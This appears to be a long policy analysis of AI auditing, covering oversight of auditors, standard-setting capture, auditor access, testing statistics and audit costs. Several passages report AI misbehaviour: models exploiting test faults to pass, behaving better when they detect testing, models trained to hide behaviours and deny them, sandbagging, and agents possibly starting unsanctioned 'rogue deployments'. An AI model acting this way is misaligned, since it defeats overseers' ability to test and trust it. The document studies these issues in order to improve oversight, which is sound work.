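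Exempting accountants saves them from following two overlapping rulebooks, and their rules on independence are much older and more detailed than any in AI. But a board of accountancy is poorly suited to judge whether someone tested an AI model competently. The exemption may also help large accounting firms take business from small specialists, who must follow the whole Act.

CDT's Miranda Bogen told CIO Dive that the California framework was a first step towards a system with more audits. Its small budget fits that description. A state Senate fiscal analysis of an earlier version estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, at most about 3% of what the PCAOB spends. The PCAOB oversees far more audits, but even $10 million a year would not pay for many inspectors who understand frontier models.

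### Auditors too important to close

An overseer's strongest threat is to put a bad auditor out of business, but the threat is less believable when there are few other auditors. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. In 2005, prosecutors investigating KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters let the firm pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another large firm.

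Small firms do not have this protection. In 2024 the SEC effectively shut down BF Borgers, an auditor with many small listed clients, over sham audits. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million because employees had cheated on professional exams, including ethics tests, and the firm had misled investigators about it, but EY continued auditing. Fake audits are worse than cheating on exams, so the difference in punishment does not prove favouritism. Still, it is hard to imagine a regulator closing EY for almost any offence.

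The choice of auditors is much wider for hiring software than for frontier models. A 2025 California Assembly analysis named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI as examples of auditors for hiring software. Among frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI are both being assessed by METR. Suppose four organisations can audit frontier developers, and conflicts of interest rule out two of them for a particular company. If the state suspends one of the other two, the company has only one auditor left. That auditor can charge what it likes and knows that it is safe from suspension too.

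The FRONTIER Act's mandatory revocations might not work in such a small market, because officials would be tempted to decide that no failure had happened. Milder penalties are easier to use. In 2023, for example, Germany's regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. EY kept its existing clients but lost business to competitors.

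An AI overseer could do the same, or ban the individuals who led a bad audit and let their colleagues continue. It could also keep a small public team ready to take over an audit when it suspends an auditor. The team would be expensive and often idle, but without it a suspension would leave a developer with no audit.

### Testing the inspectors

A falling deficiency rate can mean better auditors or more forgiving inspectors. The PCAOB could test this by having its current inspectors regrade old files. In 2023 it reviewed 230 Big Four audits and found serious deficiencies in about 26% of them. It could draw 50 of these files at random, remove the firms' names and the earlier findings, and give them to inspectors who had not seen them. If the inspectors apply the 2023 standards, they should fail about 13. If they fail only four, much of the recent improvement came from more forgiving inspectors.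 The board's members would also have to publish the inspectors' results before removing any findings, since Kramer suspects that the changes happened after the inspectors had finished.

If California began inspecting AI auditors, it could run the same check on its own officials, because the registry law will leave it with ten years of files. It could also copy the staggered start that helped Gipper and colleagues. The state could inspect a random half of the registered auditors of hiring software in the first year and all of them in the second. In both years, a separate team would recalculate a sample of results from both halves. If inspection works, the first group should make fewer errors in the first year, and the other group should catch up in the second. If the two groups made equally many errors throughout, California would do better to spend the money on repeating more of the audits.

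## Which standards auditors apply and who writes them

An overseer can check whether an auditor followed the standards, but readers still learn very little from a careful audit against a weak standard. An AI audit needs two kinds of standard: criteria, which set out what the developer has to do, and auditing standards, which set out how the auditor has to check it. Each frontier developer currently writes most of its own criteria in its safety framework, and auditing standards for frontier AI barely exist.

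### How a careful developer can fail and a careless one pass

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release equally capable models. Alder's framework promises that outside experts will spend 100 hours trying to break the model's safeguards before release, but the company rushes the launch and the experts spend only 80. Birch's framework promises "appropriate testing", and its experts spend 10 hours.

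| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 100 hours | "Appropriate testing" |
| Work done | 80 hours | 10 hours |
| Audit against its own framework | Material deviation | Pass |
| Audit against a common minimum of 40 hours | Pass | Fail |
| Audit against a common minimum of 5 hours | Pass | Pass |

If an auditor judges each company against that company's own framework, Alder fails and Birch passes, though Alder did eight times as much testing. A customer who saw only the conclusions would pick the wrong supplier. Under a common minimum of 40 hours of testing, Alder would pass and Birch would fail. The auditor should still report that Alder broke its promise, because otherwise promises above the minimum would be meaningless. A minimum of 5 hours might be worse than none, since Birch could then advertise that it meets an official standard.

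Illinois sets no levels like these, so an audit there could well fail Alder and pass Birch.

### Reviews of compliance with a framework

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, but only Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

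The reviewer needs some way of turning the framework's promises into things to check. Suppose a developer promises to protect its model weights from theft. Homewood and colleagues describe three options:

1. The reviewer uses the promise as it stands and judges whether the developer kept it.
2. The reviewer turns it into a list of controls, such as a rule that two employees must approve any copy of the weights, and checks each one.
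3. The reviewer turns it into a list of processes, such as managing access to the weights, and rates how mature each one is.

A list of controls is recommended for all but the most basic reviews. This makes sense, but whoever writes the list decides much of the result. A developer that writes its own list will naturally choose controls it already has.

Homewood and colleagues also sketch three levels of ambition. In the "minimalist" version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads documents such as public reports and organisation charts, and the developer announces only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, the accountants work with technical experts every year to examine codebases and monitoring systems. The developer publishes a summary and delays some of its plans until it complies in key areas.

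The evidence that such reviews improve compliance comes from other fields, where research has found, for example, that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This is reasonable evidence that a review would push Alder towards 100 hours, but a review would give Birch no reason to do more than 10.

Homewood and colleagues note that the frameworks of Meta and OpenAI also defined acceptable risk partly by what competitors had already released, so the standard could change as competitors released new models. If a rival launched a model without a particular safeguard, a developer with such a clause might drop the same safeguard and still pass its review.

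### What "generally accepted" means in accounting

In 1941, after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the SEC began requiring auditors to state that they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", though nobody had yet written those standards down. The American accountants' professional institute published them in 1947, and its members approved them the next year. They were a short list of general rules, such as that auditors must be independent and gather enough evidence.

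Today the phrase refers to rules from recognised bodies. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of listed American companies, subject to the SEC's approval, and a board of the accountants' professional association writes those for audits of private companies. Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Other bodies usually write the criteria, meaning the accounting rules that companies follow. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) notes, for example, that a private organisation writes them in Japan.

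Illinois borrowed the phrase for frontier AI, where only half of what it usually refers to exists. Auditors can follow ISAE 3000, the international board's general standard for checking things other than accounts. It covers planning, evidence and reporting, but not how to test whether a model's safeguards work. The research literature doesn't fill this gap either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that over 66% of the audits it reviewed were concepts or proposals, and that most didn't systematically follow a standard.

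The first Illinois auditors may therefore set the standard through their own practice in 2028. Brundage and colleagues expect AI companies, customers, investors and insurers to press for compliance with standards before the law requires it. They see this as a useful stopgap, but it gives the companies early influence over what counts as normal practice. Judges could then accept that practice as proof of care, as Edelman found they did with employers' anti-discrimination policies.

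Early practice can last a long time. When the PCAOB took over standard-setting in 2003, it adopted the profession's existing standards as "interim" rules, and it did not replace some of the most basic ones until 2024.

### How companies can shape a European standard

The EU has gone further than any American state in writing common criteria for AI. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, including hiring software. At the European Commission's request, JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is working out the details. The Commission reviews each finished standard and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves, but an outside auditor would probably use the same standards.

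Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how large companies gain influence over the writing of standards. National standards bodies vote, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One participant described people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position but can still choose what to stress.

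Staff time may matter more than votes. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the text. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, reports that big technology companies' staff attend meetings for up to 80 hours a week, presumably a combined figure for several people. One nonprofit participant needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

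Companies that already have an internal policy can also offer it as the first draft, and others then have to argue for changes. Much of this account comes from people who spoke anonymously to a group with a clear point of view. But the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

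### Two counts of the same committee

JTC 21 does not publish its members' affiliations, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages. It found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, which together made up 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete but saw no reason to suspect bias. That seems too confident, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee. The ITU put JTC 21's size at more than 300 experts. If there were exactly 300, the list would be missing 157 people, and the true share from companies and consultancies could range from 26%, if none of them came from business, to 78%, if all of them did.

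The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The "independents" might include consultants. The results are on a platform closed to outsiders, and the Commission's reply did not include the response rate. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

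Neither count is reliable enough to settle the matter. A published list of affiliations would settle it quickly, but the Commission says it does not hold one. The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

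### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest test so far of whether membership changes a standard's text concerns the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. According to a participant quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard behind the certificates that Anthropic and others hold. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

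Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The Act also defines risk as risk to people's health, safety and rights, while the standard defines it as risk to the organisation. Under the standard's definition, a vendor of hiring software could weigh unfair rejections against lost sales. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable.

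JTC 21 instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, which in October 2026 became the first that the Commission cited under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lacks some of the Act's requirements, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities, according to a comparison in *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body. Consumer advocates took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and a small-business organisation led the working group.

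The big companies therefore did not get the text they reportedly wanted, which is good evidence that a public body with a veto can limit capture. But the argument delayed work on the standard by more than a year. The EU has since postponed its rules for most high-risk uses until December 2027 so that standards can be ready, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Some participants suspected that companies were stalling on purpose. Nobody has shown this, but companies benefit from the delay even if they lose the argument.

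Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers a management system, so a vendor that follows it may still sell a hiring tool that treats women unfairly.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Developers can sign it or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. One chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

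The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of organisations sent comments. Model providers also had dedicated workshops with these experts, which other groups did not attend. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

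The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office and suitable third parties. Drafters discussed removing this requirement, but the final Code kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories must have independent evaluators test their models unless a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

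Both exemptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating every test for a minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a developer cannot hire evaluators if none are available. But if a developer offers only five days and poor access, good evaluators may all refuse. The AI Office would have to look at the terms offered as well as the number of refusals.

These evaluators test models and do not have to audit whether the company follows its framework. Each signatory writes its own framework, though the Code prescribes the steps in some detail. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. This could raise standards when one developer invents a better test. But the leading developers largely determine the state of the art, so if they all shortened their testing, a lenient auditor could treat the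 shorter period as normal.

### Why developers have to take part

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that companies have the expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and are the main users of those specifications. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because such rules would exclude every provider of AI systems.

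People who write audit standards have a strong reason to listen to developers. An outsider might write a rule that a person must review every alert about an AI agent, not knowing that the system produces 50,000 alerts a day. A developer's engineer would spot the problem at once and could suggest a better rule.

Developers' knowledge is a much weaker argument for letting them decide than for consulting them. An engineer who knows how many alerts there are also works for a company that would save money by reviewing fewer of them. A committee can hear her evidence, publish it with her employer's name, and leave the vote to people without a stake. The EU comes closer to the reverse, because consumer, environmental, small-business and trade union bodies have a legal right to take part but no vote, while businesses can influence the votes of national delegations. California will also have to decide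 how much to defer to the company engineers in its working groups on verifiers.

### Four remedies and their costs

David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent board in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They argued that producing more auditing standards could do harm, because conflicting standards multiply and people ignore them. The board would keep revising one set of methods as the technology changes, and its standards would cover the whole development process as well as the finished product. Brundage and colleagues would also let a similar body accredit auditors and fine them for serious violations.

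Thirty experts at $300,000 a year each would cost $9 million a year, which is little compared with what developers spend. Finding thirty who know frontier models and have no ties to a developer would be much harder. Only two of the PCAOB's five board members may be current or former certified public accountants. As a similar compromise, an AI board could reserve a minority of its seats for people from the industry.

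Funding places for civil society costs less. The EU gives the four bodies with a right to take part a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards of every kind. The trade unions' confederation receives €366,000 of this, and its representative described the work on AI as a full-time job. More money would let these groups attend more meetings and hire engineers, but they could still lose every vote.

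A legislature or regulator can also set minimums. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail, though in February it had no plans to do so. Birch would fall short of a public minimum. But officials may choose a bad number, or one that soon becomes obsolete. Forty hours of expert attacks could be far too little once AI agents can search for weaknesses around the clock. Alder might also cut its testing from 80 hours to 40, because that would be enough to comply with the law.

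A sunset date, on which a standard expires unless renewed, would deal with obsolete numbers and might have ended the PCAOB's interim rules sooner. But the ITU says that standards often take 18 to 36 months to write. With a two-year sunset, a committee that needs 30 months would have to start the replacement before it finished the original. Renewals would also favour large companies, which can afford to send staff to every round. Sunsets therefore suit a small permanent board better than a committee of volunteers. The old standard should stay in force until the new one is ready, so that nobody gains by stalling.

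### Telling expertise from influence

A company may persuade a committee to change a standard because it is right, or just because it has more people at the meetings. The records of JTC 21 could help to show which was the case. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment on the committee's drafts during a public enquiry. The committee then meets to decide what to do about the comments.

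Researchers could remove the names from 1,000 of these comments. Engineers with no stake in the result would rate each comment's technical merit and say whether it would make the standard stricter or looser. The researchers would then look up who sent each comment and whether the committee accepted it. If the committee accepted 60% of large companies' proposals to loosen a standard but 30% of equally good proposals from everyone else, that would be strong evidence of influence beyond expertise, and a good reason to take votes away from industry. If the committee accepted equally good comments at the same rate whoever sent them, the companies would be winning because they send more good comments, and paying for engineers to work with civil society would help more than excluding anyone.

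The study would miss influence over the first draft, so the researchers should also compare that draft with the policies that companies submitted. They would need the committee's records and its members' affiliations, which CEN and CENELEC keep private.

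## What auditors can see and what their tests can show

An auditor can apply a standard only to what the developer lets them see. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, and that its staff test this before every release. An auditor who can only question the model can check whether it refuses. To find out whether staff ran the tests, the auditor needs the company's records and probably has to talk to the people involved.

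### Four kinds of access

The argument for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outsiders testing the leading private models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send prompts and read the answers. The paper described three other kinds of access and argued that auditors with white-box and outside-the-box access could examine far more.

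| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude about the weapons claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to prompts | Whether the model refused the requests the auditor tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How close the model came to answering |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Whether dangerous knowledge remains behind the refusals |
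| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Whether staff ran the tests and what they did about bad results |

One example is a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model could pose as a conservative in many conversations and as a liberal in many others, then compare the answers. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two. If it doesn't, the model almost certainly isn't adapting to the user's politics, even in conversations nobody tried. Methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, so auditors can rarely be this sure in practice.

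Further training matters because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge behind them. A small amount of new training can make that knowledge accessible again, which is a serious problem if someone might steal the weights. Auditors can find other faults by examining training data. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

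Documents alone are not enough either, because they describe what the company intended to build, which is not necessarily what it built. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself.

Auditors should also list exactly what they saw, since people use labels such as "grey-box access" differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions, but not the model's weights.

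### What has changed since 2024

A few companies now show evaluators much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the model's raw reasoning (the working it writes out before answering), OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored those models.

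This allowed METR to draw a conclusion about the companies that nobody could have reached by questioning a public chatbot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The terms of the exercise were weak, though. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and thought were of little relevance.

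In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work in OpenAI's offices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

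The time evaluators get has improved much less. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). SecureBio had eight days for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In so short a time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

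The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They say the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, corresponds to what the Code calls "best practice", and they think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. If regulators accept this reading, a developer could sometimes comply with the Code by providing the kind of access that Casper and colleagues called insufficient.

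Evaluators can also receive more material than they can read. Those who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had six days on site. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

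### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and the model passes them all. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate *p* at which it would have a 5% chance of doing so, which is about 3/*n*. For 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 tests about once in 20 attempts, so the auditor can't rule out a failure rate that high.

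At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. To be equally confident that the system fails no more than once a day, the auditor would need three million clean tests. A 0.3% rate is also less safe than it sounds when people are trying to cause the failure, because someone who makes 1,000 attempts can expect about three successes.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 50 questions and reworded each one 20 times, the 1,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 50 independent ones, which would put the bound closer to 6%.

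A harder problem is that tests may not resemble real use. Suppose people use a model a million times a day, 1% of those uses are long sessions in which it works alone as an agent, and it fails in 20% of those sessions. That makes 2,000 failures a day. An auditor who tests only short conversations might run a million tests without seeing a failure and conclude, with 95% confidence, that there are at most three failures a day.

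Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Records of real use help, because an auditor can pick sessions from them at random to sample what people actually do with the model. A new model has few such records, so this works better after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

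Even deciding what counts as passing a test can be hard. METR measured the length of software tasks by how long they would take a person, and tried to estimate the length at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR treated none of these figures as robust, and relied partly on the wider trend in AI and on scores that OpenAI supplied.

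### When the tested system behaves differently

More tests don't help if the system behaves differently outside testing. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that met pollution limits in official tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust as the cars were driven. An AI developer could likewise show auditors a safer system than the one it sells or uses internally.

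It could also happen by accident. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal during a 20-day evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a small change, such as a looser filter or a new tool, can make an audit's conclusion outdated.

Recent models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better when they do. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Apollo was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test. Black-box results are therefore no longer "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described them in 2024.

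Good test results can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether this has happened, and that finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

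### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, a few private documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
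| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
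| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate teams | Almost nothing | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 would probably never find out. An auditor at AAL-3 should notice a large hidden training run if the company keeps good records of its computing power. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

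They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, roughly those that in the past year have built a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

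AAL-2 is probably the right next step, but it generously assumes that developers are largely honest. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at this level is less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes, whereas financial auditors have to look for material fraud as well. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the audited model is the one customers use, which would catch a careless mismatch, but a company as determined to deceive as Volkswagen might still pass. Cost is a poor reason to stop at AAL-2, since even several million dollars a year is a small sum for any developer that Illinois requires to have an audit.

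### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Even grey-box access can reveal parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Long evaluations also take staff time and can delay a release.

Thieves also target evaluators. The attackers who stole METR's access key used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR (2026) has since added spending alerts and tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards rather than to public models.

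Still, the risk from auditors may be no greater than the risk developers already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen. There are several ways to let auditors in while keeping the secrets safe:

- **Remote tests.** The auditor sends tests to the developer's servers and gets back results, so the weights never leave. The auditor can first practise on a mock version of the model. Some requests could still reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over what the auditor may ask for.
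- **Secure hardware.** A sealed computing environment hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside normal use.
- **Work on site.** OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers company devices that never left the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
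- **Divided teams.** Each auditor sees only part of the secret material, as happens when companies share confidential data before a merger. The drawback is that no auditor may see enough to notice how the parts interact.

Confidentiality agreements can back up all of these, but they may also restrict publication. OpenAI could legally block METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

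Auditing on site is probably the best choice for now, because it can already be done with full-sized models. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable. Otherwise a developer could get a better report by hiding the worst evidence.

### What an audit should cover

For a frontier developer, the audit should cover:

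1. Every capable model the company runs, including those it uses only internally or adapts for particular customers.
2. The system in its current settings, and the same model with its safeguards off.
3. Records of real use that the auditor picks at random, with customers' personal details removed.
4. The security of the weights, and an account of what the company uses its computing power for.
5. Records of release decisions, and private interviews with the people who made or opposed them.

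Illinois's access clause guarantees auditors only "materials", so a developer there could refuse interviews and direct tests. The auditor's report should list what the developer refused, how long the work took and which changes would invalidate the conclusion. For example, the conclusion might no longer hold if the developer lets the model send emails without approval.

Hiring software needs a narrower audit. The main question is whom the tool selects, so white-box access would rarely help much. The auditor needs the applicants' data and the employer's settings, but *Access Denied* (2025) reports that outside auditors typically struggle to get the information they need.

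### Does deeper access find more?

The experimental evidence for access is weaker than the arguments for it suggest. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. They then had an AI investigator look for the behaviour with different tools. The investigator identified it in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped with some of the easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but often reduced success with harder ones.

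This is evidence against the claim that white-box audits find more, but it isn't decisive. The investigator was a small model that may have used the tools badly. The best tool bypassed the normal chat format. Many commercial products don't allow this, so an auditor might still need the developer's help to use it. The experiment also did not test the value of access to documents or staff.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one model correctly, and two once they could train the models. Five models is far too small a sample to show that the extra access helped. METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI each found new weaknesses, but nobody ran a comparison team without inside access.

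Anthropic's evaluators could compare the problems auditors find with different levels of access. On the next model, one team would use only queries for the first month, gain access to records and staff in the second, and gain access to the model's internals in the third. Another team would use only queries for all three months. At the end of each month, both teams would give a list of problems to a separate group to confirm.

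Suppose both teams confirm five problems in the first month. By the end of the second month, the team with access to records and staff has confirmed 14 and the other has confirmed seven. In the third month, each finds two more. If several releases gave similar results, auditors should insist on records and interviews, and developers could withhold the models' internals with little loss. If most of the extra problems appeared in the third month instead, developers would have to find a safe way to share internals.

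## Which firms bear the cost and which escape it

Records, interviews and longer tests make an audit better but also more expensive. An audit duty can spread this cost unfairly in two ways. Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. And if the state rarely checks compliance, careful companies pay for audits and publish the results while careless ones do neither. Exempting small firms helps with the first problem, but large companies can still ignore the law.

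### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, and the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. From late 2004, the SEC applied the section to American companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million, and repeatedly postponed it for smaller ones.

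In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies just above that line with similar companies just below it. Complying nearly doubled audit fees. Companies that complied also reported earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but on balance the section reduced the market value of small firms. In 2007 the SEC and the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls, and an SEC survey then found that average compliance costs had dropped by about a fifth.

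The exemption also gave companies an incentive to stay small. If a company with $74 million of public shares grew by 2%, its audit fee could double. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies below the threshold behaved as if they wanted to stay there. These companies invested less than comparable companies, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings.

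Frontier developers are much larger. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, including the time of the developer's own staff. The figures here are illustrative.

| Company's annual revenue | $20 million | $500 million | $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue if everyone pays $2 million | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Share if the largest company's audit costs $10 million | 10% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

The $500 million company spends 40 times as large a share of its revenue on the audit as the $20 billion company, or eight times if the larger company needs a bigger audit. Even so, spending 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company survives, whereas spending 10% could. A revenue threshold of $500 million, like the one in Illinois, therefore deals with most of the fixed-cost problem, although trade groups say it will cover more startups as they grow. The threshold also gives developers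 little reason to stay below it, because turning away a few million dollars of profitable business would cost more than the audit.

### What New York requires of employers

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows how companies can escape an audit duty by keeping quiet. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants, or to choose staff for promotion, has three duties:

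1. It must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
2. It must post a summary of the audit on its website.
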